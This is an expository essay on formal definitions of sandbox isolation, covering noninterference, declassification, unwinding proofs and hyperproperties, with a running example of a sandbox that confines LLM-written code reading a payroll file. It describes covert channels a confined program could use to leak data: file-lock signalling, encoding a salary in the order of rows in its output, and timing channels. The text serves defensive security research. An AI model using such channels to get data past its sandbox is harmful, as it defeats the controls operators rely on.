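# Noninterference and declassification as definitions of sandbox isolation

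## What sandbox isolation has to mean

A sandbox is a controlled environment for running untrusted code. Web browsers have long used sandboxes for scripts on web pages, and AI agent developers now use them for programs written by language models. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining such programs on an ordinary Linux machine, describes how a single task may install packages, run tests, fetch files from the web and execute generated Python dozens of times a minute, when nobody knows in advance what the generated code will do. Engineers usually describe a sandbox by which files the code may open, which hosts it may contact, and which requests it may make to the operating system.

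Those limits are a mechanism. Calling a sandbox "isolated" is a claim about the result, that whatever code runs inside cannot learn or change certain things outside. Since the 1970s computer scientists have tried to state that claim precisely enough to prove it. The central idea in their work is noninterference, which means that if one party is forbidden to affect another, nothing the first does changes what the second sees. Declassification is the deliberate release of information that noninterference would hold back. Most useful sandboxes need some declassification, because users need to get a program's results out.

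### A payroll file and a signing key

Suppose an analyst, A, wants the average salary in each department of a company. A language model writes a program, S, to compute it. S runs in a sandbox, reads the payroll file P and passes its result to a release component R, the only software that sends anything to A. The same machine holds a key K, which the company uses to sign its software updates and which S does not need. We call K, P, S, R and A domains, meaning parties or parts of the system whose actions and observations we track separately.

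The company requires that nothing about the key K reach S or A, and that something about the payroll file P reach A. Switching the machine off would meet only the first requirement, and removing every protection would meet only the second. The difficulty is to meet both at once and to specify exactly how much information about P should reach A.

Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, divided threats to stored information into unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information does not reach parties who may not have it, so S must not learn K. Integrity means that parties without the authority to do so cannot influence data or decisions, so S must not overwrite K. Availability means that people get what they are entitled to, so the analyst must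 receive the averages even if S runs forever or crashes. The models in Landwehr's survey leave out availability, and a sandbox that never lets S start would fully satisfy the other two goals.

### Why permissions do not settle it

The obvious way to meet both demands is to use the protection that computers already have. File permissions let the operating system block S from opening the key file, and memory protection lets the processor block S from reading the memory of another program that has loaded the key. Both are forms of access control, which determines who may read or write which object.

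Access control does little to protect the payroll file. S has to read P, so the company grants it permission, and from then on the contents are in S's own memory. Landwehr noted that in typical systems anyone who may read a file may also copy it and pass the copy on. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) make the general point in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation. They also point out that fixing this with stricter permissions would be circular, because one would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak, and identifying those programs is the problem access control was supposed to solve. Other familiar defences have similar limits. Encryption protects data on its way to a program but not after the program decrypts it. A firewall lets some traffic through without checking whether it carries secrets.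 The Java sandbox restricted much of what applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran, could do, but a malicious applet could still send data back to the host it came from.

The key K may still reach S through other programs, even though S never gets permission to open it. The company's signing service must read K in order to sign, and it also writes a log, which S may be able to read. These permissions are harmless individually but together make a path from K to S. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) criticised the access controls of its day for governing only immediate access to objects and ignoring the paths that a whole collection of rights implies.

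Information can also leak without passing through a file. The Bell and LaPadula model, the best-known access-control model of the period, stops users from reading above their clearance and from writing below it. Landwehr reports Millen's observation that a system can respect both restrictions and still pass information downwards through the error code it returns when it refuses a request. Even the narrower question of who can end up with which permission is hard to answer. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can decide, for arbitrary rules about granting rights, whether a given right will ever turn up in a given place.

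NIST, the US standards institute, now treats the two concerns as different controls. One enforces authorised access to information and resources. The next, on information flow, regulates where information can travel, as opposed to who may access it (STIG Viewer, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). Myers (1999) had already complained in *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* that sandboxing and access control were either too restrictive or too weak, and the payroll example shows both problems. If S is cut off from R, the analyst gets nothing. If S is connected to R, no permission determines what S may put in its answer.

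### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), the classic statement of the difficulty, describes a customer who calls a service that somebody else wrote. The service needs the customer's data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Unlike a faulty computation, which gives the customer wrong answers, a leak usually leaves no sign.

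Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, meaning that no program, once confined, could leak. He did not require every program to still work under confinement, and a misbehaving one may well get stuck. He then listed ways a service might get data out and sorted them into three kinds of channel.

Storage channels use anything that the operating system keeps for the service and that somebody else can later read. A file left in the owner's directory is a crude example. Lampson's subtler example uses file locks. Many systems stop one program from opening a file for reading while another has it open for writing, so one program can send another a bit by either opening a file or leaving it closed. Suppose that S may only read three files that an accomplice outside the sandbox can write.

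1. S opens or closes the first file to stand for a 1 or a 0, then opens the second as a signal that the bit is ready.
2. The accomplice finds the second file locked, tests the first, notes the bit and opens the third file to acknowledge it.
3. S sees the acknowledgement and closes the second file.
4. The accomplice closes the third, and the next bit can follow.

S never writes a byte to any file, and every single operation passes its permission check.

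Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are those not meant to carry information at all. In his example, a service varies its load on the machine, and a program running at the same time measures the slowdown. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect is not exactly zero. Among later writers, Landwehr calls Lampson's covert channels "timing channels", and many others also count hidden storage, such as file locks, as covert.

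Legitimate channels are the outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner must see to be paid, and whose exact amount the service can use to encode the customer's data. He wrote that restricting the form of the bill might cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that getting it to zero takes more drastic measures. The original list of leaks therefore included a channel that the policy allows on purpose. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which returns to the problem for learned AI agents, treats the bill as a covert channel. Lampson's classification is more useful here, because one can at least hope to close a covert channel, whereas closing a legitimate one means giving up the service.

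In the payroll example, the table of averages plays the role of the bill. S can hide a salary in the order of the rows without writing anything false, because ten departments can be listed in more than three million orders, enough to encode one person's pay to the dollar. R could prevent this by sorting the rows, but S could still hide information in the rounding, the choice of units, and the wording of any note it attaches.

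Lampson proposed a remedy called masking, in which the caller, rather than the confined program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This works for a bill because the customer can compute the amount owed from the vendor's published prices, without relying on the service, and the vendor may refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system has to hold the program to a schedule fixed in advance, perhaps by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. Where that uses too many resources, Lampson's alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Masking does not work for the averages, because a caller who could determine S's answer beforehand would have no reason to run S.

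The operating system itself cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it to block every channel through which data might escape. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of these channels in a system of even moderate complexity. That is a good reason to define isolation by what each party can observe rather than by a list of channels.

### States, actions and domains

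To speak exactly about what parties observe, one needs a model of the machine. The standard one, in the form that Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gave it, has few parts. There is a set of states, one of which, s₀, is the initial state. A state is a complete snapshot: the contents of every file, all memory, every lock. There is a set of actions, and a set of outputs that actions can return. Three functions connect them:

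- step(s, a) is the state that follows when action a happens in state s;
- output(s, a) is the result that action a returns in state s;
- dom(a) is the domain to which action a belongs.

The function run applies step to each action in a sequence α in order, starting from s. If α is empty, run(s, α) is s, and if α is an action a followed by a sequence β, it is run(step(s, a), β).

A short run of the payroll machine looks like this.

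| Action | dom | Effect on the state (step) | Returned result (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| install the key | K | the key store holds a new key | nothing |
| record salaries | P | the payroll file holds the figures | nothing |
| read payroll | S | the sandbox's memory holds a copy | the figures |
| submit a result | S | R's inbox holds S's text | nothing |
| release | R | the analyst's folder holds what R lets through | nothing |
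| view the result | A | no change | the contents of the folder |

The model has a fixed initial state, so a secret can enter only through an action. The key and the file are therefore represented by the processes that act on them. K stands for whatever process installs, replaces or uses the key, and P for whatever process writes the payroll figures. Asking whether S can learn K then means asking whether K's actions make any difference to the outputs S gets back.

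Here S is an observer, meaning the domain from whose viewpoint we compare two runs, together with exactly what that domain can see. Transitions in this model take no time, so, as Landwehr warned, the model tends to hide any channel that depends on how long something took. If S can read a precise clock on the real machine and the model has no clock, a proof about the model does not cover what S learns from timing. More generally, Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers can observe.

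The model also makes Lampson's "arbitrary program" precise. It contains no program text for S, only the actions that the sandbox makes available to S, and a program is anything that issues those actions in some order. A statement about every sequence of actions therefore covers every program that the sandbox might run, including buggy programs and programs written by an attacker with full knowledge of the machine.

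One could instead prove a property of a single program. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, from the 1970s, describes a mechanism that a compiler could include to prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on its confidential input. Someone has to repeat that proof for the next program, which an agent may produce seconds later. A property of the sandbox needs to be proved only once, but it must hold for all of S's programs, whether they compute averages honestly or try to smuggle out a salary.

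Watching programs as they run cannot replace either kind of proof. Suppose S contains the instruction "if the director earns more than 200,000, set the flag to 1", and the flag starts at 0 and is visible to the analyst. If the director earns less, S writes nothing to the flag, and a monitor that checks each write detects no violation. Yet the analyst can infer from the 0 that the salary is not above 200,000. The leak comes from the difference between this run and a possible run with a higher salary, which is why Sabelfeld and Myers call confidentiality a property of the set of all possible executions and not of any one of them.

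### Who may influence whom

What remains is to write down which influences the company accepts. A policy is a relation between domains, written u ⇝ v for "u may influence v". Every domain may influence itself. The payroll policy adds three arrows:

P ⇝ S, S ⇝ R, R ⇝ A.

Any flow without an arrow is forbidden. K has no arrow to S or A, which captures the requirement about the key. S has no arrow to K, so S may not alter the key either. One relation can therefore express both confidentiality and integrity. P and S have no direct arrow to A, so whatever the analyst learns about salaries has to come through R.

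An older and very common way to write a policy is to give every domain a label and let information flow only from lower labels to higher ones. The military's four levels, from unclassified to top secret, are the familiar example. Denning showed that labels need not form a single ranking. In one of her examples, each label is a set of properties drawn from medical, financial and criminal, and information may move only to a place whose label includes all the properties the information already has. A value computed from medical and financial records takes the union of the two labels. An ordering is called a lattice if any two labels have a least label above both and a greatest label below both, as they do here.

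If labels are sets drawn from {key, payroll}, K gets {key} and S gets {payroll}. Neither set contains the other, so no information may flow between K and S. This protects the signing key better than a ladder of levels would. With S at "public" and K at "secret", S could not read the key but could overwrite it, because information may flow upwards.

Labels cannot express the policy for the payroll file. If the analyst's label is the empty set, nothing that depends on P may reach A, not even averages. If it is {payroll}, S may send A the entire file and R has no purpose. No other label helps. Rushby proved that labels can express exactly the transitive policies, those in which u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w always imply u ⇝ w. The payroll policy is intransitive because P may influence S, S may influence R and R may influence A, but P may not influence A directly.

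Denning argued that flow must be transitive. If a program may copy a value from one place to a second, and from there to a third, then forbidding the direct copy achieves nothing, because the two permitted copies have the same effect. This argument is sound when the middle place only passes the value along, but the company put R in the middle to do something else.

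## Noninterference for a deterministic system

The signing key K is the simpler half of the payroll policy. No arrow joins K to any other domain, so the company does not have to decide how much about K to reveal. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the standard definition for this case in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's actions do not affect what the second group can see. They call a group isolated if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it. The company wants K to be isolated from P, S, R and A.

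This definition restricts effects, whereas the Bell and LaPadula rules restrict accesses, so a system can satisfy either one and violate the other. An error code that reveals a secret breaks noninterference even if no forbidden read or write takes place. Conversely, Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* notes that noninterference lets a user with low clearance copy one secret file to another, because nobody with low clearance sees any difference.

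Goguen and Meseguer set aside some problems that a proof of noninterference does not solve, including verifying users' identities and stopping people from inferring secrets from information they are allowed to have. The payroll averages can reveal a secret this way, because the average salary in a department of one is that person's salary.

### Deleting actions and comparing the results

To find out whether K's actions make any difference to S, one can run the machine, run it again without K's actions, and compare what S gets back. Rushby expresses the deletion as a function called purge, which removes from a sequence every action whose domain may not influence the observer v:

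- purge(α, v) is empty if α is empty;
- if α is an action a followed by β, and dom(a) ⇝ v, then purge(α, v) is a followed by purge(β, v);
- if α is an action a followed by β, and dom(a) may not influence v, then purge(α, v) is just purge(β, v).

A system is secure for a policy if, for every sequence of actions α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Here α is everything that has happened on the machine so far, and a is an action the observer now takes to find something out, which Rushby describes as an experiment. The left side is the result the observer gets, and the right side is the result it would have got if the forbidden domains had never done anything. The system is secure if the two results are equal for every experiment after every history.

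A machine has only two domains, K and S, which share one bit of memory, a scratch register that starts at 0. S has two actions, "store", which sets the register to 1, and "read", which returns the register's contents. K has one action, "sign", which needs the register for its arithmetic. In one design, the clearing machine, "sign" resets the register to 0 when it finishes, to avoid leaving a trace of the key. In a second design, the restoring machine, "sign" saves the register's contents before using it and puts them back at the end. The table gives the result of S's "read" after five histories.

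| History α | purge(α, S) | "read" after α, clearing machine | "read" after α, restoring machine | "read" after purge(α, S), either machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sign | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| store | store | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign, store | store | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| store, sign | store | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The clearing machine fails in the last row. S stores a 1 in the register, waits, and reads it again. If the register now holds a 0, K has signed something in the meantime. This reveals when the company signs its updates, but nothing about the digits of the key. Anyone who could make K sign at chosen moments could use the register to send S a message, much as Lampson's service used file locks.

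The restoring machine is secure for every history, not only these five. The register holds the same value after "sign" as before it, so it holds a 1 exactly when "store" appears in the history. Purging for S never removes a "store", so it never changes the register's final value.

The definition compares a run that includes K's actions with one that does not, but it also covers the company's worry that S could tell one key from another. Suppose two histories are the same except that K installs different keys. Both purge to the same sequence, so on a secure machine S's results after either history equal its results after that sequence, and S cannot tell the keys apart. Conversely, suppose S always gets the same results after two histories with the same purge. A history and its purged version have the same purge, because purging twice has the same effect as purging once, so S gets the same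 results after both and the machine is secure. Noninterference is therefore a requirement on pairs of runs that differ only in what the observer must not learn.

The payroll file does not fit this definition. P and S are not allowed to influence A directly, so purging for A deletes everything they did, and the machine would be secure only if the averages never reached the analyst. Rushby concluded that intransitive policies have no useful meaning under this definition, and they need a modified purge.

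### From whole histories to single steps

The restoring machine was easy to prove secure because it has only one bit of state. A real system has far more states and infinitely many histories, so nobody can check every history. The unwinding theorem, Rushby's version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer, replaces checks on whole histories with checks on single actions.

The proof starts with a choice. For each domain u, whoever is doing the proof decides which states look the same to u, written s ~u t. This must be an equivalence relation, so that, for instance, if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. The theorem then needs three conditions, for all states s and t, all actions a and all domains u:

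1. Output consistency: if s and t look the same to the domain that takes action a, then a returns the same result in both.
2. Step consistency: if s ~u t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a). States that look the same to u still look the same after the same action.
3. Local respect: if dom(a) may not influence u, then s ~u step(s, a). An action by a forbidden domain makes no change that u can notice.

If all three hold, the system is secure. The proof is by induction on the length of the history and establishes that if s ~u t, then run(s, α) ~u run(t, purge(α, u)).

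The claim is immediate for an empty history, because neither run takes a step. Suppose it holds for β, and let α be an action a followed by β. There are two cases.

If dom(a) may influence u, purge keeps a, so both runs execute a. By step consistency, step(s, a) and step(t, a) look the same to u, so the claim for β applies to the remaining actions.

If dom(a) may not influence u, purge deletes a, so only the run from s takes a step. By local respect, step(s, a) looks like s to u. Since s looks like t to u, step(s, a) also looks like t to u, and the claim for β again applies to the remaining actions.

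When both runs start in the initial state s₀, the claim gives run(s₀, α) ~u run(s₀, purge(α, u)) for every α. By output consistency, any action a that the observer u takes has the same result in those two states, which is the definition of security.

On both scratch-register machines, "read" returns the register's value, so output consistency requires that states 0 and 1 look different to S. On the clearing machine, "sign" takes state 1 to state 0, and this single transition violates local respect. On the restoring machine, "sign" changes nothing, "store" leads to state 1 from either state, and "read" doesn't change the register. K gets no result from "sign", so all states can look the same to K. The three conditions then hold, and the machine is secure for histories of any length.

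A failed check does not always mean a leak, because the proof may have used the wrong relation. Rushby also proved that every secure system has some choice of relations that meets the three conditions, although finding one for a large system can take most of the effort. One such choice treats two reachable states as the same to u if every sequence of actions ending with one by u would return the same results to u from both states. On the clearing machine no other relation was possible, so the failed check means there is a real leak.

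### Noninterference for a single program

The same idea applies to a single program, where the secret is in memory at the start instead of arriving through somebody's actions. Each of the program's variables is either public or secret, and we assume for now that the program is deterministic and always finishes. The program satisfies noninterference if any two starting memories that agree on the public variables lead to final memories that also agree on the public variables. Sabelfeld and Myers trace this formulation back to Cohen's early work on "strong dependency".

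Let `salary` be secret and `out` public. The program `out := salary` fails because salaries of 90,000 and 120,000 give different final values of `out`. Denning calls this an explicit flow, since the statement directly transfers a value. The program `out := salary; out := 0` passes, even though `out` briefly holds the salary, because the definition compares only the final memories. If the analyst could watch `out` while the program ran, we would have to compare the intermediate values too, and the program would fail.

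The flag that gave away the director's salary was an implicit flow, in which information passes through a choice between branches. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* has a short example, in which x is a secret that is either 0 or 1 and y is public:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

When the program finishes, y equals x, although no statement copies x directly. A salary below 262,144 has at most eighteen binary digits, so eighteen such statements would copy it exactly.

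### What a monitor of one run misses

A monitor that tracks only which values a program copies will miss this flow. Fenton designed an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, to prevent such flows. According to Denning, it attaches a label to each variable and to the program counter, the part of a computer that tracks which instruction comes next. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, the program counter's label becomes secret, and the machine skips assignments to public variables. In the example above, a run with x = 0 enters the branch, and the machine skips the assignment, so y stays at 1. A run with x = 1 never enters the branch, so y stays at 1 too. Fenton proved that skipping these assignments is enough to prevent the leak, even though the machine checks nothing in the second run, as long as each variable's label never changes. The machine must also skip them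 silently, because stopping with an error message that the analyst could see would reveal that x was 0.

Problems arise when a monitor lets a variable's label change with its contents, which is convenient because programs reuse variables. Such a monitor allows the assignment in the branch and relabels y as secret. In a slightly longer program, y and z both start out public.

| Statement | Run with x = 0 | Run with x = 1 |
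|---|---|---|
| `y := 1; z := 1` | y and z are 1 and public | y and z are 1 and public |
| `if x = 0 then y := 0` | the branch runs; y becomes 0 and secret | the branch does not run; y stays 1 and public |
| `if y = 1 then z := 0` | the branch does not run; z stays 1 and public | the branch runs on a public condition; z becomes 0 and public |

At the end of both runs, z is public and equals 1 − x, so the analyst can learn the secret. The monitor correctly handled every statement that ran, but in each run the leak depends on an assignment that did not run, so the monitor did not change a label for it.

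To catch this, the monitor would have to determine what the branch not taken would have written. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that this means evaluating every possible path, which is not feasible while the program runs. The alternative is to treat everything the program does after branching on a secret as secret until the program ends. This is safe but leads to what they call label creep, in which labels only become stricter and results end up too secret to use. In the payroll example, once S had branched on a single salary, it could write nothing public for the rest of its run.

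A compiler has an advantage here because it can examine the whole program. The certification mechanism of the 1970s checks that the policy allows information to flow from each condition to every variable that either branch could change. Sabelfeld and Myers add that a checker of this kind can drop the program counter's secret label after the branches rejoin, because the program reaches that point whichever branch it took. But the compiler also rejects some harmless programs. For example, if the policy forbids only flows from z to y, the certification mechanism rejects `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, although the assignment can never run.

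### Why no single log can show a violation

Many security rules apply to each run of a system separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". A log of one run with a file read followed by a network write is enough to prove that the system broke this rule.

A single log cannot show a violation of noninterference. Suppose the log of a scratch-register machine shows that S stored, K signed, and S then read a 0. On the clearing machine, this log is part of a leak. But a machine whose "read" always returns 0 could produce the same log, and that machine is secure because S's results never depend on anything. To show the violation, we also need the run in which K does nothing and "read" returns 1.

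Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory around this difference. A trace is a record of one run, and a trace property is a set of allowed traces. A system satisfies the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, where each system is a set of traces, so it can restrict how a system's traces relate to each other. Noninterference is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

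Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by one run but can be refuted by a small fixed number of runs. For deterministic programs that always finish, two runs refute noninterference if they start with the same public data and end with different public data. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation shows up in at most k finite traces. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it. The rule that the system must never output all k shares, even across separate runs, is k-safety, and refuting it can take more than two runs.

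Two runs can be turned into one by running the program next to a copy of itself, a technique called self-composition. Take a program C and make a copy C′ in which every variable has a new name, so x becomes x′ and y becomes y′. Then run C followed by C′. The original program satisfies noninterference if, whenever the public variables and their copies start out equal, they also end up equal, whatever the secrets were. For the implicit flow above, the combined program is:

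`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0; y′ := 1; if x′ = 0 then y′ := 0`

When the combined program starts with x = 0 and x′ = 1, it ends with y = 0 and y′ = 1, so a single run demonstrates the leak. Proving that a program has no leak requires showing that no starting values of the secrets lead to such a difference. This is an ordinary claim that a program never reaches a bad state, and there are well-developed methods for proving such claims.

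Self-composition is more precise than a compiler's labels. Label-based systems reject `output := secret; output := 0`, which is harmless, while self-composition accepts it because it matches the definition exactly (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004, *Secure information flow by self composition*). Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system becomes an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. They did not find an equally complete method for properties that no fixed number of runs can always refute. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies self-composition to system designs written in TLA, a logic for describing how systems change state. Engineers already check industrial designs with TLA tools, and can use the same tools to check for information leaks.

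### Why no procedure can check every program

Self-composition gives a precise form to the question of whether a program satisfies noninterference, but no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program.

Suppose such a procedure existed. Take any program Q that needs no input and uses neither "salary" nor "out", and build a new program that runs Q and then executes `out := salary`. If Q finishes, the new program copies the salary, so it violates noninterference. If Q runs forever, the new program never reaches the copy and its public behaviour is the same for every salary, so it satisfies noninterference. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore decide whether Q finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program (the halting problem), so the supposed procedure cannot exist. The certification paper uses much the same argument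 for its own condition, which concerns flows in individual executions.

The argument uses little that is specific to noninterference. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If at least one program has the property and at least one does not, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to noninterference because `out := 0` has it, `out := salary` does not, and two programs that always produce the same results from the same memories either both have it or both lack it. The theorem's proof also runs an arbitrary Q before a well-chosen program.

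Strictly speaking, these results apply to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so one could in principle examine them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so exhaustive search is infeasible in general.

An automatic checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a leaking program must therefore reject some harmless ones, as the compiler does. A sandbox for generated code can rely on inspecting each program before running it only if its users accept that it will sometimes reject harmless ones. Monitors have a similar limit. The certification paper cites a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure executions of a program.

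### Proving the sandbox instead of the program

The sandbox can instead make it unnecessary to answer the question for each program. The purge definition covers every sequence of actions, and therefore every program that S might run. The halting problem does not prevent such a proof, because it rules out a procedure that handles all programs. Engineers need one proof about one machine, which they can design to make the proof possible. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a proof of this type.

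Real programs may choose each action based on earlier results instead of issuing a fixed list. The definition still covers them, by induction on the actions of S. If S has issued the same actions and received the same results so far in a run where K acts and a run where K does nothing, a deterministic program chooses the same next action in both. Because the machine is secure, that action also returns the same result in both, so S's two runs never differ.

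Rushby shows how ordinary access control can support such a proof. Divide the machine's memory into named locations, and for each domain list the locations it may observe and those it may alter. The enforcing system, which is usually the operating system together with the processor, must then meet three requirements:

1. The result of an action depends only on locations that its domain may observe.
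2. If an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that its domain may observe.
3. An action changes only locations that its domain may alter.

Rushby calls these the reference monitor assumptions, after the part of a system that checks every access. The lists must also fit the policy. If u may influence v, then v must be allowed to observe everything that u may observe. If u may alter a location that v may observe, the policy must allow u to influence v. Two states look the same to a domain if every location it may observe has the same contents in both. With this definition, the three unwinding conditions follow when all these requirements hold.

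For K and S, which may not influence each other, the conditions on the lists require only that neither may alter any location that the other may observe. The clearing machine fails because K alters the register and S observes it. The restoring machine passes, but only because the model treats "sign" as one indivisible step, which never changes the register's value. If S could run while K was halfway through signing, the engineers would have to model the smaller steps and prove the conditions for them as well.

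This theorem avoids known leaks in Bell and LaPadula's original model partly because it assumes that the lists never change. Rushby explains that some of the leaks came through operations that change permissions. The machine stores the table of permissions, and users can get information from it, but the older model did not count it among the objects to protect. If a sandbox can grant or withdraw permissions while it runs, its designers have to check each of those operations directly against the unwinding conditions.

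A proof about all programs is also stricter than a proof about one. If S may observe the memory that holds the key, the sandbox fails even if every program run in it so far has been harmless, because another program could read the key. The engineers cannot rely on the generated code being harmless and have to remove S's access to the key.

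## Nondeterminism, termination and timing

The purge definition assumes that a machine in a given state responds to a given action in exactly one way, and that it always responds. Sandboxes often break both assumptions. Programs that share a processor take turns in no fixed order, encryption software draws random numbers, and a generated program may loop forever.

*A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) allows for several responses by replacing the functions step and output with a single function, which gives a set of possible pairs of result and next state for each state and action. S may now get different results after identical histories, so we can no longer require that S get "the same result" with and without K's actions. We have to compare either the results that could occur or how often they occur.

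### Possible results and probable results

Nondeducibility, which Sutherland proposed in 1986, requires that the observer can never rule out anything the secret domain might have done. In van der Meyden and Zhang's version for inputs, for every sequence of secret actions and every observation the observer could make, some run of the machine must contain both.

McCullough's generalized noninterference is closely related. In Clarkson and Schneider's form, it requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂, some run t₃ has the secret inputs of t₁ and the public inputs and outputs of t₂. Researchers call such definitions possibilistic because they ignore how likely each run is.

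Suppose a program reads a secret bit h, prints h 99% of the time and prints the opposite bit otherwise.

| Secret bit h | Chance of printing 0 | Chance of printing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

The program passes both possibilistic tests because it can print either bit whatever h is, so seeing a 1 doesn't rule out that h is 0. But an analyst who at first thought both values of h equally likely should be 99% sure of h after one run. After three independent runs, the majority of the printed bits is wrong about three times in ten thousand. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, uses almost the same program to show that passing a possibilistic test doesn't prevent such leaks, except that its program leaks whether a secret number is odd. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* describes a system that prints either the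 secret text or a random string. It satisfies generalized noninterference because any text the observer sees might have been the random string.

Probabilistic noninterference requires each sequence of public outputs to have the same probability however the secret domains behave. O'Neill and colleagues compute that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each path through the program, then adding the results for the paths that print the sequence. The 99% program fails because it prints 0 with probability 0.99 for one secret and 0.01 for the other.

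The probabilities must be exactly equal. If the program printed h 50.1% of the time, a single run would reveal almost nothing, but after a million runs the more common output would equal h about 98% of the time. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) defines the property similarly, with an observer who enters the same input repeatedly and counts how often each output appears.

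Two versions of the probabilistic definition are in use, and *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) distinguishes them. The weaker version requires only that the observer's results be independent of the secrets present at the start. The stronger version requires them to be independent of the history of secrets at every step. If the company replaces the key K while S is running, the weaker version does not cover the new key.

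Requiring equal probabilities can also rule out a secure system if the definition compares the wrong quantities. McLean describes a system that must write each public output to a protected audit log before printing it. Anyone who knew the latest log entry could predict the next public output perfectly, but no secret leaks because the log entry does not cause the output. He concluded that a breach requires public output to depend on secrets both statistically and causally. The definition by O'Neill and colleagues avoids this problem because it varies the behaviour of the secret users, which does not affect the public output in this system.

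Possibilistic definitions remain useful when nobody knows the probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next. If secrets cannot influence its choices, it is reasonable to allow any choice and leave the probabilities unspecified. The danger is that a later implementation may make those choices in a way that leaks secrets.

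### The refinement paradox

Engineers often begin with a specification that leaves some choices open, then settle them while building the system, which is called refinement. The finished system's runs are a subset of those the specification allows, so refinement preserves any property of single runs. For example, if every run of the specification prints exactly one bit, so does every run of the finished system.

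Here is a specification of two lines, which O'Neill and colleagues also use:

1. Read a secret bit x.
2. Print 0 or print 1.

It allows four runs. The table shows which of them survive in two finished programs.

| x | Printed bit | Specification | Program that always prints 0 | Program that prints x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | allowed | can occur | can occur |
| 0 | 1 | allowed | cannot occur | cannot occur |
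| 1 | 0 | allowed | can occur | cannot occur |
| 1 | 1 | allowed | cannot occur | can occur |

The specification satisfies generalized noninterference. Both programs refine it correctly, but one reveals nothing and the other reveals x. The leaking program has a run t₁ in which x is 0 and it prints 0, and a run t₂ in which x is 1 and it prints 1. Generalized noninterference then requires a run t₃ in which x is 0 and the program prints 1, but the refinement has removed that run. Refinement can therefore break generalized noninterference by deleting runs that the definition requires.

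This can happen without malice. If a program may print either bit, the compiler might have it print whatever value a register already holds, which could be x. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing in 1989 that a correct refinement can lose the specification's security, and Morgan with the name "refinement paradox". A scheduler can cause the same failure because it also makes choices that the design left open.

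One solution is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to the observer at the start keep looking the same. A violation is a pair of possible runs, so removing runs cannot create one. The drawback is that a program may not show the observer the result of a fair coin toss, even when doing so is harmless.

O'Neill and colleagues allow the coin toss. In their model, a list of 0s and 1s, fixed before the program starts, settles each open choice, and the program must leak nothing for every possible list. They found that public and secret choices need separate lists. Suppose a program reads a secret x. If x is 0, it makes a secret choice that has no visible effect. It then makes a public choice between printing 0 and printing 1. If a single list starting 1, 0 settles both choices, the program prints 0 when x is 0, because the secret choice has used up the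 1, and prints 1 when x is 1. On the payroll machine, K and S should therefore not draw from the same random number generator, because S might be able to work out how many numbers K has taken.

Their lists are also limited because the entries cannot depend on values that arise during the run, so the method does not rule out the compiler that prints x. Ruling it out requires constraining the refinement itself. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) proves that its concrete machine has exactly the behaviours of the abstract design, so no needed run can disappear. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) instead requires the concrete system to meet the unwinding conditions on single steps whenever the abstract design does.

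### Joining secure components

Proving a property of each part of a system does not always prove it for the whole. Suppose the company adds a backup device to the payroll machine. In each round the device tosses a coin to get a bit x, shows x to S, takes a bit y from S, and publishes x xor y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. This is a one-time pad, a form of encryption in which a random bit hides each bit of data. The device shows x to S so that S can decrypt its backup later.

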